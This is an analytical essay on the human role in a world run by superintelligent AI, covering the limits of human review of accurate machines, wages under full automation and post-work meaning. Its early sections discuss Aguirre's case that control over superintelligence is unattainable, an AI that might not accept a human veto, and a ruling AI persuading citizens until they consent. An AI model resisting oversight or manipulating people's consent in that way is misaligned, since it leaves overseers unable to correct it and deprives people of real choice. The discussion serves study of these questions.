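Suppose a machine approves or rejects 1,000 loan applications and gets 950 right, and a reviewer then overrules 100 of its decisions. With only two options, each reversal either corrects a mistake or creates one, so she helps only if more than half of those 100 decisions were wrong. But the machine made only 50 mistakes. Even if she caught them all, she would also reverse 50 correct decisions, and the total would still be 950. A reviewer who overrules 10% of the decisions of a machine that is right 95% of the time can at best match its accuracy.

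In general, if the machine is right a share *a* of the time, and the reviewer overrules a share *q* of its decisions, of which a share *p* were wrong, accuracy becomes

a + q(2p − 1).

She could help by intervening less. If she overruled 20 of the machine's decisions and 15 of those had been wrong, the number of correct decisions would rise to 960. But 20 decisions picked at random would include only one mistake on average, so she would have to be very good at choosing which to overrule.

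Her task gets harder as the machine improves. The table shows how many good decisions she can wrongly overrule before she cancels out the benefit of catching the machine's mistakes, if she always catches 60% of them.

| Machine is right | Mistakes in 10,000 decisions | Mistakes she catches | Good decisions she can spoil before breaking even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 300 | 300, or about 1 in 32 |
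| 99% | 100 | 60 | 60, or 1 in 165 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 6 | 6, or 1 in 1,665 |

It is generous to assume that people would catch 60% of the mistakes throughout. A better machine makes fewer obvious mistakes, so those that remain are the ones a person is least likely to recognise. Rare mistakes are also easier to overlook. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for a target object. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

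If there are more than two options, the reviewer can spot a mistake and still replace it with another. If she picks the right alternative to a wrong decision only half the time, her changes do more good than harm only when more than two-thirds of the decisions she overrules are wrong.

A human veto can still be justified when the reviewer has information the machine lacks, such as an allergy that a patient mentioned at the bedside and nobody recorded. This advantage shrinks as the machine gets access to more information. A veto can also be justified because some mistakes are far worse than others. A nurse who stops an amputation because she thinks the surgeon has the wrong leg delays the operation by an hour if she is mistaken. If removing the wrong leg is a thousand times worse than an hour's delay, she does more good than harm even if she is right only once in 500 times. The case for a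 human veto is therefore strongest where an action is irreversible and waiting does little harm. It is much weaker in a fast-moving war or epidemic, where delay can be disastrous.

### Too fast, too many and too persuasive

These calculations all assume that the reviewer has time to consider each case. In the second Abu Dhabi tournament, each player had 45 minutes plus five seconds a move, and an unassisted engine came third. Nickel reported that the next event would probably allow an hour plus 15 seconds a move, so that people could play "a more constructive role". Unlike a tournament organiser, a government facing a foreign rival usually can't slow the pace for both sides.

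Volume causes a similar problem even when no single decision is urgent. Suppose an AI settles 20,000 benefit claims a day and a proper review takes ten minutes. One official can review 48 claims in an eight-hour day, so the ministry would need about 417 officials to check them all. A single official would check fewer than one claim in 400. Her sample could show whether the system was reliable on average, but she would almost never catch the particular mistake that left a family without money.

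Reviewers also tend to judge a decision using information from the machine that made it. In the 2014 tournament, Erdogan Günes had a winning attack but exchanged pieces instead, because several engines rated the position as about level whichever move he played. Nickel thought Günes had trusted them too much. During the three and a half minutes Günes spent on the move, his opponent was watching a different engine, Komodo, and noticed the attack. In later tests, one leading engine took 80 minutes to find it. Günes made the final choice, but he based it on information from the systems he was supposed to be checking. He needed another engine, since few people could have worked out the attack unaided.

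A reviewer with doubts will often ask the AI to explain itself, and AI is already very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. It also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

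Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, with messages of about 50 words that took a minute and a half to arrive. Its usual messages had nearly 300 words and came almost instantly. These limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which suggests that making more claims helped whether or not they were true.

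In the last experiment, an AI also outperformed professional fundraisers when each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. This fading does not help if an official signs at the end of the conversation and can't withdraw the signature. The result therefore gives some support to a waiting period between an AI's argument and a person's approval, although nobody measured the effect after a day or a week.

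The people in these experiments were members of the public discussing matters on which many had no strong view, not officials reviewing an AI's decision. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue, and a trained auditor with access to the records should be harder to persuade. But the AI was also far from superintelligent, and it had only a few minutes to persuade people by text.

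### Does a superintelligence absorb power?

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, thinks the problem goes beyond bad reviewing. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) defines meaningful human control by five abilities. People must be able to understand what the system is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that control of this kind over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable, for three reasons:

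- Control sets people against the system they are trying to control, and a faster and more capable opponent will eventually win whatever limits it starts with.
- Even if the system's goals were perfectly aligned with people's, it would think so much faster and in such depth that their control would be impossible or would mean nothing.
- Competition pushes companies and governments to delegate more and to weaken whatever controls they have.

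Aguirre concludes that a race to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. As AI becomes more general and autonomous, he writes in a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, it will "less and less bestow power" and "more and more absorb power". In a country that won the race, the machine would hold power instead of the leaders. Chess engines are far better than any player and have taken power from nobody, but this is consistent with his claim because they are neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre's earlier essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead.

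Perhaps the best reply is that people don't have to outwit a superintelligence if its makers have succeeded in making it want to obey them. Aguirre's first reason assumes a contest, but a system that stops when told to isn't competing with anyone. His second reason assumes that people must understand a system to control it, but people often direct experts they can't follow. A client who knows no law can tell her barrister to settle the case, and the barrister must settle it. Similarly, a parliament that didn't understand an AI's war strategy could still tell it to end the war.

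This reply works better for giving orders than for checking. The client can see that the case is over, but she can't tell whether the barrister settled it for a fair sum. A veto that works only because the AI is willing to accept it gives people no protection against an AI that isn't, and they may be unable to tell which kind they have. An obedient superintelligence would leave people with a real deciding role and a very weak checking role. The value of the deciding role then depends on whether people can tell the machine anything it doesn't already know.

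### Saying what one wants

An 80-year-old woman with cancer can choose between a treatment that would probably give her ten more months, mostly in hospital, and one that would give her six months at home. An AI may know far better than she does how long each would keep her alive, and if she overruled its forecast, she would probably be wrong. But whether four extra months are worth the time in hospital depends on what matters to her, so by saying what matters she helps define which treatment is best, rather than checking the AI's answer.

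Public decisions, such as the town's choice between a swimming pool and a bus route, mix forecasts and values in the same way. People might therefore exercise a useful veto over a superintelligence more by choosing between plans whose consequences it has described honestly than by auditing its figures.

People can be wrong about themselves too. The woman may expect to hate the hospital and then enjoy the company, and an AI that had followed thousands of similar patients might predict this better than she could. The AI would then have a good reason to tell her. But going home would not necessarily be a mistake, because she may care about more than how contented she will be.

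A superintelligence could probably predict many of people's choices. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions as it predicted each person would. It matched their answers 85% as often as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. A far more capable system with access to years of someone's messages and purchase records should do better on most everyday questions.

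People may form some preferences only while making a decision. A couple deciding whether to have a child may have no settled preference until they have talked about it for months, and the conversation partly creates the answer. An AI could perhaps predict the outcome of that conversation, but even a correct prediction would not do everything that the couple's decision does.

Suppose a neighbour is 99% certain that you would lend her your car. If she takes it without asking, you have reason to object, even though she may well have predicted your answer correctly. Asking would have given you the chance to refuse, set a condition or mention that the brakes need attention. Your agreement would also have given her the right to take the car, which her confidence could not. Similarly, even if a perfect poll predicted the winner of an election the day before, nobody would have the right to take office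 on the strength of that poll.

Predicting what people want is a reasonable substitute for asking them when asking is impossible or hardly worth the trouble. Doctors already try to work out what an unconscious patient would have wanted, and few people would want an AI to consult them about every carton of milk. A wrong guess about milk is easy to reverse, but relying on prediction becomes more worrying as the stakes rise and the choice becomes harder to undo.

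Even a system that always asks for people's consent could undermine it by trying to influence their answer. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to human persuaders. A ruling AI with the same skill could predict that citizens would approve its plan, talk to them until they did, and then report truthfully that they had agreed. Recording what people want before the AI recommends anything would at least let someone ask later what had changed their minds.

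## Paid work when AI does everything better

Few people can earn a living by telling an AI what they want, so most would still need something to sell. Some economists think people could still sell their labor even if an AI did every task better. The main reason is *comparative advantage*, an idea David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain trade between countries. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output to do it than anyone else would, even if someone else does the task better.

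### Who should do the cooking?

In an hour, an AI can write 100 plans or cook 50 meals, while a person can write one plan or cook five meals. The AI is 100 times as fast at planning but only 10 times as fast at cooking.

| | Plans in an hour | Meals in an hour | What each meal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 plans |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 plans |

The person should cook because she gives up few plans by doing so. If the AI cooks the 50 meals a town needs, the town loses the 100 plans the AI could have written in that time. If ten people spend an hour cooking them instead, the town loses only the ten plans those people would have written, so it ends up with the same number of meals and 90 more plans.

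A worker's best job depends on her comparative advantage, but her pay depends on the price of the AI's time. If anyone can rent the AI for $1 an hour, its meals cost two cents each, leaving aside ingredients. Nobody will pay her more than ten cents for the five meals she cooks in an hour. Writing plans would pay one cent, so cooking is still the better job.

Low pay would matter less to a cook if everything she bought became equally cheap. If she earned ten cents an hour, an hour's pay could buy five meals, as many as she cooks in that time, or ten plans, though she could have written only one. But her rent may not fall. If a data centre company would pay $5 a day for the land under her room, her landlord has no reason to accept less. She would have to cook for 50 hours to pay one day's rent, so she could not live on her wages.

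### Will computing power stay scarce?

The most she can charge rises with the price of an AI's time. If AIs had such valuable work to do that an hour of their time cost $2,000, she could charge up to $200 an hour for cooking. The optimistic case therefore depends on computing power staying scarce relative to demand.

The economics blogger Noah Smith gives the best-known version of this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In his example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value if an AI doctor uses it for an hour's appointment, but $2,000 if an AI engineer uses it. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same hour. Because the computing power is worth more in engineering, the human sees the patient, even though the AI doctor would produce five times as much value.

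Critics usually reply that computing power will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that abundant AI would make society richer, and a richer society would find more valuable uses for it. But his example holds the amount of computing power fixed. If another unit cost only $10 to supply, companies would buy one for engineering and another for the appointment, and keep buying until the last unit earned about $10. The human doctor, who produces a fifth as much as the AI in an appointment, could then charge at most $2. Even if the total amount of computing power is limited, high wages require extra units to be expensive.

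Computing power for AI may be expensive. Smith cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But AI also competes with people for energy and land, and similar competition pushed horses out of cities. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles made better use of the urban land and human effort that horses required.

When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had called well-paid work possible, not certain. He now wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. His optimistic case therefore depends partly on politics, and in a nation where an AI makes the top decisions, the AI would set that limit. A reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, argues that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions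 that fail once AI is strong enough. The cooking example suggests a narrower criticism, which is that the theory implies there will be work for everyone but not that the work will pay enough to live on.

### Paying people for the computing power they save

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages if AI could do all valuable work and computing power kept growing. The answer depends on which work is essential to growth. The economy cannot keep growing without more *bottleneck* work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, science, delivery, decision-making and defence. *Supplementary* work is also valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. It might include crafts, literature, hospitality, the work of judges and academic economics.

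In the model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people produced energy while machines made everything else. Machine output would keep growing but the energy supply would not, until the shortage made it worth using computing power to produce energy too. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because Ricardo's theory doesn't require both trading partners to specialise. A very large partner can produce both goods, and its costs then determine their relative price.

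People could still do bottleneck work alongside the machines, but employers would pay them only for the computing power they saved:

wage = A × c

Here c is the computing power a machine needs to replace an hour of the person's work, and A is the value of what one more unit of computing power would produce. If replacing a bookkeeper takes 1,000 units an hour and one more unit would produce two cents' worth of output, she earns 1,000 × $0.02 = $20 an hour. In the long run A settles at a constant, so she still earns $20 an hour after the country has built a hundred times as many data centres. Supplementary workers earn less than this formula gives, because employers would automate their jobs if the wage were higher.

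Her wage therefore stops growing while the economy continues to grow. Suppose people's work is worth 60 units of computing power and machines supply another 40, so labour receives 60% of income. If the machines' computing power grows a hundredfold, to 4,000 units, labour receives 60 out of 4,060, or about 1.5%. After another tenfold increase, it receives 0.15%. Total wages haven't changed, but nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

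Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the fall in labour's share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also find that wages are highest at a particular labour share, so they would drop if the share fell below that level.

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, they would already have moved if that increased total output, so they must be adding at least as much where they are. The argument fails if the zone needs land or minerals that the AI economy also wants. Restrepo concedes this but replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that wages and land rents together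 would still rise. Workers who own no land would not receive those rents, so they could still be worse off.

Even if total wages rose, some people could lose a great deal. If automation is limited mainly by computing power, machines take over gradually and workers have time to move to other jobs. If it is limited by knowing how to automate a task, a breakthrough could suddenly cut a profession's pay, while workers whose tasks nobody can automate yet temporarily earn much more.

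### How wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a gloomier result about wages. They divide jobs into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do each. If there are always enough harder tasks, people never run out of work that machines can't do, and wages may rise forever. But if human tasks have a maximum difficulty, as the limits of the brain suggest, machines can eventually do them all and wages collapse.

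Wages can also fall before machines reach the last task, because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Investment pushes the other way, since a larger stock of machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. The result depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Case | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
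| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the last task |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but hard ones remain | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

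With the values Korinek and Suh use, full automation lowers the wage to about 36% of its starting level if technology doesn't otherwise improve. This is also what a worker in their model would produce with no machines. A crane driver today earns much more than he could with his bare hands, partly because the crane needs a driver. If cranes no longer need drivers, he loses that extra pay. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing power, so his guarantee about total wages doesn't rule out this loss. The two models therefore differ more in what they compare the final wage with than in the wage itself.

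Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. If minerals receive 10% of output, wages in the business-as-usual case peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after about 25 years, even though some tasks always remain for people. But AI that automates research could raise everyone's pay, because better technology makes workers more productive too. Korinek and Suh expect both effects but don't combine them in one model.

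A government could protect wages by holding back automation. In the simulation, this reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the country loses almost all the output it could have had. The government could then give workers more money by automating everything and sharing the proceeds, so it would need a reason other than income to protect their jobs.

Labour data from late 2026 can't establish which of these cases is closest to reality. In *Creative destruction*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) cite figures showing that the share of American workers who used AI at work doubled to 40% between 2023 and 2025. Borretti's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes every advanced economy as effectively at full employment, though this is a loose description rather than a statistic. Junior staff now make up a much smaller share of Anthropic's new technical hires, but one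 AI company is weak evidence about a whole economy.

High employment and rising wages would fit both business as usual and the early years of the baseline AGI case, in which wages rise before they collapse. Current data can show who is losing work now, but not what people would earn if AI could do everything, because the data come from an economy in which AI still can't do many tasks without people.

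### When the person is part of the product

Machines limit a worker's pay only if customers will accept a machine instead. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that people will increasingly pay for things whose value depends on a human providing them. He calls this part of the economy the relational sector, and it includes nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality and craft. He opens with Starbucks, which tried automating more and employing fewer staff, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop.

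The argument is that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will have more money left over and spend much of it on human attention. Something similar happened with food. Farms employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employ less than 2% now, because food became cheap and people spent their extra income elsewhere. Imas cites research that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

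Imas says relational sectors already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He claims that labour's share of income will remain substantial, but not that it will stay at its present level. He is less hopeful about developing countries, many of which make standardised goods for rich ones. Borretti points out that nothing happens if all the podcasters go on strike, so relational jobs might give workers little leverage even in rich countries.

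The evidence on whether people will pay more for human work is mixed. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people valued a human-made art print 44% more when it was the only copy, but valued AI-made work only 21% more. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested 654 people's reactions to a short story. Readers who knew that AI had written it rated it lower, but they gave up as much money and working time to finish it as other readers did. Afterwards, almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI. People's stated preference for human work may therefore be a poor predictor of what they buy.

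Conlon and Schwardmann tested the idea most directly, in a market for simple computer games. Amateurs and creative professionals each designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, with three rounds of changes. Another AI gave the same agent a single instruction, with no chance to test the result. In the first study, players were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. The professionals' games also sold for less than the AI's, although the professionals had expected theirs to be worth 17 cents more.

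Revealing each game's designer to players made no detectable difference. The AI's games had an advantage of 6.8 cents when players didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did. Telling players that their money would go to the human designer didn't help either. However, they played each game for about a minute and never met its designer. This is strong evidence against relying on a "made by humans" label for everyday entertainment, but we can learn little from it about whether parents would replace a teacher who has known their child for years.

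Customers sometimes prefer a machine because it isn't a person. In *Human or Robot?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analysed 241,517 deliveries from Alibaba's parcel stations and found that people were more likely to choose a robot when the contents were private. Bad weather made them more likely to choose a human courier, but this effect was much smaller. A patient might likewise prefer to discuss an embarrassing illness with software.

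### Imitation and the limits of demand

If people value human work because they believe a person did it, sellers of good AI imitations could earn the money instead. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures and chose a favourite. Whatever people thought of AI art, between a third and two-fifths chose as their favourite an AI picture they believed a human had made. An accurate label would correct the mistake, but dishonest sellers would have good reason to remove it.

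Live services are harder to pass off as human work, at least until robots look human. Korinek and Suh describe a robot priest that makes occasional deliberate mistakes so that nobody realises it is a robot. Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human even if they could tell the difference. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Most parents probably wouldn't, but they might still want a nurse to sit with the child.

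The economist Philip Trammell raises a different objection in a comment on Imas's essay. People are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, and the rich have always spent more than the poor on human performers, yet almost none of today's total spending goes to performers. Trammell thinks this is because people kept inventing other things to buy. AI could speed up such invention, so what billionaires buy today may not predict what everyone will buy once they are as rich. Imas replies that machine-made goods displaced craftsmen while most households were still short of money. In Imas's view, demand could return to human work once basic goods are cheap, but no economy has yet been rich enough to test this.

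Customers also have limited time. A therapy session takes an hour of the client's day as well as the therapist's. If everyone earned a living from 30 hours a week of one-to-one service, people would have to receive an average of 30 hours of it a week. A potter doesn't need the customer in the room, but a handmade bowl is easier to fake than a therapy session. Customers need money too. If nearly all income went to the owners of computing power, most people could buy each other's services only if the government shared that income or the owners spent heavily on human attention.

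### Jobs an AI planner might give people

An AI that ruled a nation could create jobs that a market would not. Restrepo's model implies that an AI seeking the most output would give each person the work that saves the most computing power. A retired plumber might be excellent at checking invoices, but if that saved 10 units of computing power an hour and clearing drains in unfamiliar old houses saved 5,000, the AI would have him clear drains. It could pay him more than the computing power he saved was worth, but the extra would be a subsidy.

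Physical work is the paid work most likely to remain for people at first. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects are easy for people but take machines a great deal of computation. If essential physical tasks need enough computing power, people could keep doing them for a long time and labour would keep a positive share of income. People could keep doing them indefinitely if computing power stopped growing. With ordinary progress in robotics, such work might last another decade or two, but a superintelligence that could quickly build robot factories might end most of it within a few years.

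People might also keep jobs checking AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the constraint on growth is the cost of human verification, because unchecked AI work can look useful while doing damage. Such checking could employ many people as long as AI makes mistakes they can recognise. But a reviewer who overrules a better machine can easily make its decisions worse, so in most fields the job might not last long after superintelligence arrives.

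People could still work as witnesses, since the job doesn't require them to outperform AI. A person who watches an election count or the destruction of a missile gives others a reason to trust a record that the ruling AI could have forged. Foreign governments might want such witnesses even if the ruling AI didn't require them. The work could last as long as people distrust the machines' records, possibly for generations, but it would become useless if an AI could stage what the witnesses saw. It would also employ relatively few people.

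Giving consent could remain a human role permanently, because an AI that predicts a person's answer still doesn't have her permission. Paying people to agree would give them a financial reason to say yes, but a government could instead pay them for their time whatever they decided, as many courts pay jurors. A citizen might spend a few weeks a year on a panel that could reject the AI's plan for her region. This would give her a real decision to make, but not a full-time wage.

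*Representatives*, such as legislators and union negotiators, speak for other people and answer to them. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society may reserve for humans even after machines can do it as well or better, and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. These jobs could last as long as the public insisted on them. But if AI judges were demonstrably fairer, someone facing trial might reasonably object to a human one. Lawmakers have a better claim to stay, because voters choose them partly to decide what the country should want. But there are few such posts. Even one paid representative per thousand people would employ only 0.1% of the population.

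## A life in which nobody's work is needed

Witnesses, jurors and lawmakers would be a small part of any population, so most people would have to fill their days with something other than a job. Suppose the ruling AI is aligned, everyone has good health and a secure income, and nobody expects this to change. Many people might still lack purpose, because for them having a purpose means being needed.

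### When jobs go, and when all effort goes

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom describes a "post-instrumental" condition, in which people don't need to work for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes *shallow redundancy*, in which machines take over people's jobs, from *deep redundancy*, in which they make nearly all human effort unnecessary. An accountant who loses her job to a machine can still run to get fit, or study Italian to talk to her in-laws. Under deep redundancy, tiny machines could exercise her body while she slept, and an AI could edit her brain so that she woke up speaking Italian. She could still run and study, but she wouldn't need to do either to be fit or speak the language.

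Bostrom thinks shallow redundancy is the easier problem. He wants a leisure culture that teaches people to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts, and he gives historical examples of people who lived this way. A nation ruled by a superintelligence would probably face shallow redundancy first. According to The Independent, the technology for deep redundancy could be years or millennia away.

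In an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. People get up because the rent is due and brush their teeth to avoid losing them. He thinks that without such needs people could still have great pleasure, including from beautiful or profound things. They could also give themselves *artificial purpose* by choosing a goal and limiting how they may reach it, as golfers do.

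Bostrom thinks some natural purposes would also remain, mostly because people want things from one another. If a bride asks her brother to write a speech himself, an AI cannot fulfill that request for him, even if it could write a funnier speech. A family that sent robots to perform its religious rituals would not be keeping up the tradition. Bostrom expects such "quiet" values to become more noticeable once urgent problems are gone.

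In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander finds some of this gimmicky and imagines someone who pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest. The pledge does seem contrived, because its only point is to give the friend a purpose. But the bride would want her brother's own words even if he already had plenty to do.

Purposes of this kind last only while people prefer one another to machines. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, said that a friend of his still preferred discussing her problems with him rather than with an AI, but that this wasn't true of all her friends. A father whose daughter gets better homework help from an AI can still matter to her by coming to the school play, but he would lose that purpose too if she stopped caring who came.

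### Obstacles people choose

In his dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagines a world in which machines grant every wish. He argues that people would have nothing left to do but play games, and that this would be the ideal life.

Suits defines a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. John Danaher sets out the definition's three parts in an essay for IEET, a technology think tank. A game has a goal that makes sense apart from the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the easiest way of reaching that goal, such as carrying the ball there by hand. The players accept those rules so that they can play.

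Many serious activities would become games in Suits's world. Danaher distinguishes games by design, such as golf, from "games by default", such as building a house by hand when a machine could build it at once (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). The philosopher Christopher Yorke doubts that we can imagine games good enough for Suits's utopia, because players with endless time would eventually exhaust chess. Danaher answers that people can enjoy a game until they solve it and then invent another. Alexander has a related worry about sport, that few people would watch a weightlifter if a computer could predict from his genes and training exactly how much he would lift.

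Danaher uses Suits to defend a future without jobs. *Automation and Utopia* (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that we should hasten its end, but also that automating the rest of life threatens human flourishing. Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) explains that ending work is hard to separate from automating the rest of life, because machines able to free people from dull jobs would probably also take over science and the relief of suffering, which give many people's lives meaning.

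Danaher's solution is to withdraw into a life of games, family and friendship. Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, a review of Danaher's book, describes this ideal as a "virtual utopia". Danaher argues that such a life would be good for craft, because a furniture maker who has to sell her chairs may have to cut corners, while one with a secure income can make each chair as well as she can. Competing for status could still put pressure on her, but Danaher thinks removing the economic pressure would be an improvement.

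The philosopher Thomas Hurka agrees that overcoming a difficult obstacle is valuable in itself, but he thinks games are worth less than equally difficult work that does some great good. A doctor who discovers a cure also saves lives, while a golfer only overcomes the obstacle, because, as an article in the New Statesman (2019) points out, a ball in a hole has no value of its own. According to Hammerton, Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life requires people to produce something of value, which they could no longer do if all their effort were redundant.

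Danaher replies that the skills, friendships and disappointments in a game are real even though its goal is trivial. He adds that curing disease makes sense as a purpose only if people fall ill. A doctor who hoped for an epidemic so that she could be useful would have forgotten why her work mattered. Bostrom replies to Metz that people could find meaning by loving and appreciating what is good, without having to produce it.

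These replies show that ending disease may be worth losing medicine as a vocation, but doctors would still have lost something. A nurse who skips a shift may leave a patient in pain, whereas a golfer who quits at the ninth hole harms nobody. Some people find it oppressive to be needed as the nurse is, while others rely on it to get out of bed. A team game can supply a mild version, because a player who doesn't turn up spoils the afternoon for ten others. They need her only because they all agreed to play.

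Suits anticipated the problem near the end of *The Grasshopper*, where he imagines people in his utopia who build houses or do science, and who decide that their lives would hardly be worth living if they were only playing games. They begin to persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than the machines' houses and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. So the games would satisfy these people only while they were deceived about what they were doing.

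### Life under the Minds

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels give the most detailed fictional picture of people living contentedly under far more capable machines. The Culture is a civilisation of about thirty trillion people who live on ships and huge artificial habitats across the galaxy. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, describes the Culture's Minds, AIs of almost unlimited power, as the governors of these ships and habitats.

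In his essay *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks writes that human labour in the Culture, the society he invented, is indistinguishable from play or a hobby. People travel, study, take lovers, change sex, and live for 350 to 400 years. But Banks thinks people hate to feel useless as much as they hate to feel exploited, so the Culture adjusts how much supervision its factories require to suit the number of people who want to supervise. It also has Contact, an organisation that deals with other civilisations and often tries to improve them. Few citizens work for Contact, but its good deeds let the others feel useful too.

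Any citizen can call a vote on any issue, and every person or machine affected can take part. A supervising machine usually carries out the decision, while people on a rota act mainly as go-betweens. On ships, people have less say. Banks puts their status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and says that even the most arrogant ships pretend to listen when people ask for more parkland. *The Culture*, an encyclopedia article, says that the Minds usually make major decisions by consensus, consulting citizens where appropriate. The great exception is a war on which trillions of people voted, after which some who opposed it broke away.

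Some of Banks's characters are dissatisfied with this life. In *The Player of Games* (1988), Gurgeh is one of the Culture's best game players and is bored, partly because nothing depends on whether he wins. After a drone blackmails him, he agrees to travel to an empire that chooses its ruler through a very complicated game. Playing for real stakes there makes him feel more alive than ever. His success helps bring down the empire, and he learns that the Minds had planned this and needed him for a purpose he hadn't chosen.

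In *Look to Windward* (2000), the composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write music as good as his. It could, and he wonders why he should bother. The Mind reminds him that climbers struggle for days to reach a summit and may find people there who flew up for a picnic. The comparison illustrates Suits's view of games, and many climbers would accept it. But Ziller also wants his music to add something the world would otherwise lack, and the comparison doesn't address that wish.

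The novels aren't evidence of how likely such a society is, because Banks chose to make the Minds benevolent and fond of human company. They do show that a life can be free, comfortable and busy and still leave someone like Gurgeh wanting his actions to have consequences. In the novels, such people can join Contact or leave the Culture altogether, though Contact watches over those who leave. Under a real ruling AI, people who wanted to leave might have nowhere else to go.

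### Villagers, pensioners and Go players

The best-known study of life without work comes from Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their colleagues began studying it in late 1931 and kept a file on each of its 478 families, about three-quarters of whom depended on unemployment relief. The villagers had much more time to read, and the workers' library had stopped charging them, but they borrowed about half as many books from it in 1931 as in 1929. The researchers also watched 100 people walk down the main street. Of the 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, compared with five of the 32 women. Many of the women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had households to run.

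Poverty could explain much of this apathy. Families the researchers classed as unbroken had a monthly income of about 34 schillings per person, adjusted for family size, while apathetic families had 19. A secure income would remove that cause. The difference between men and women is more worrying, because it suggests that people cope better when somebody depends on what they do each day. A household robot could take over most of the tasks that kept the women of Marienthal occupied.

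Unemployed people also lose status, and a German study suggests how much this matters. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed people in a long-running national survey and found that the unemployed became considerably more satisfied with life when they officially retired. They still had no job, but they were no longer expected to have one. If nobody had a job, people would not need to feel ashamed of being unemployed.

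Retirement is closer to the scenario, since most pensioners have an income and a respectable position. Ayse Yemiscigil and colleagues studied 8,113 American adults, using the ages at which people qualify for state pensions to separate the effect of retiring from the reasons people retire. Retirement raised people's sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who left jobs they disliked. But it may not be good for everyone, since Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% just after they turn 62, when many first claim a pension and stop working.

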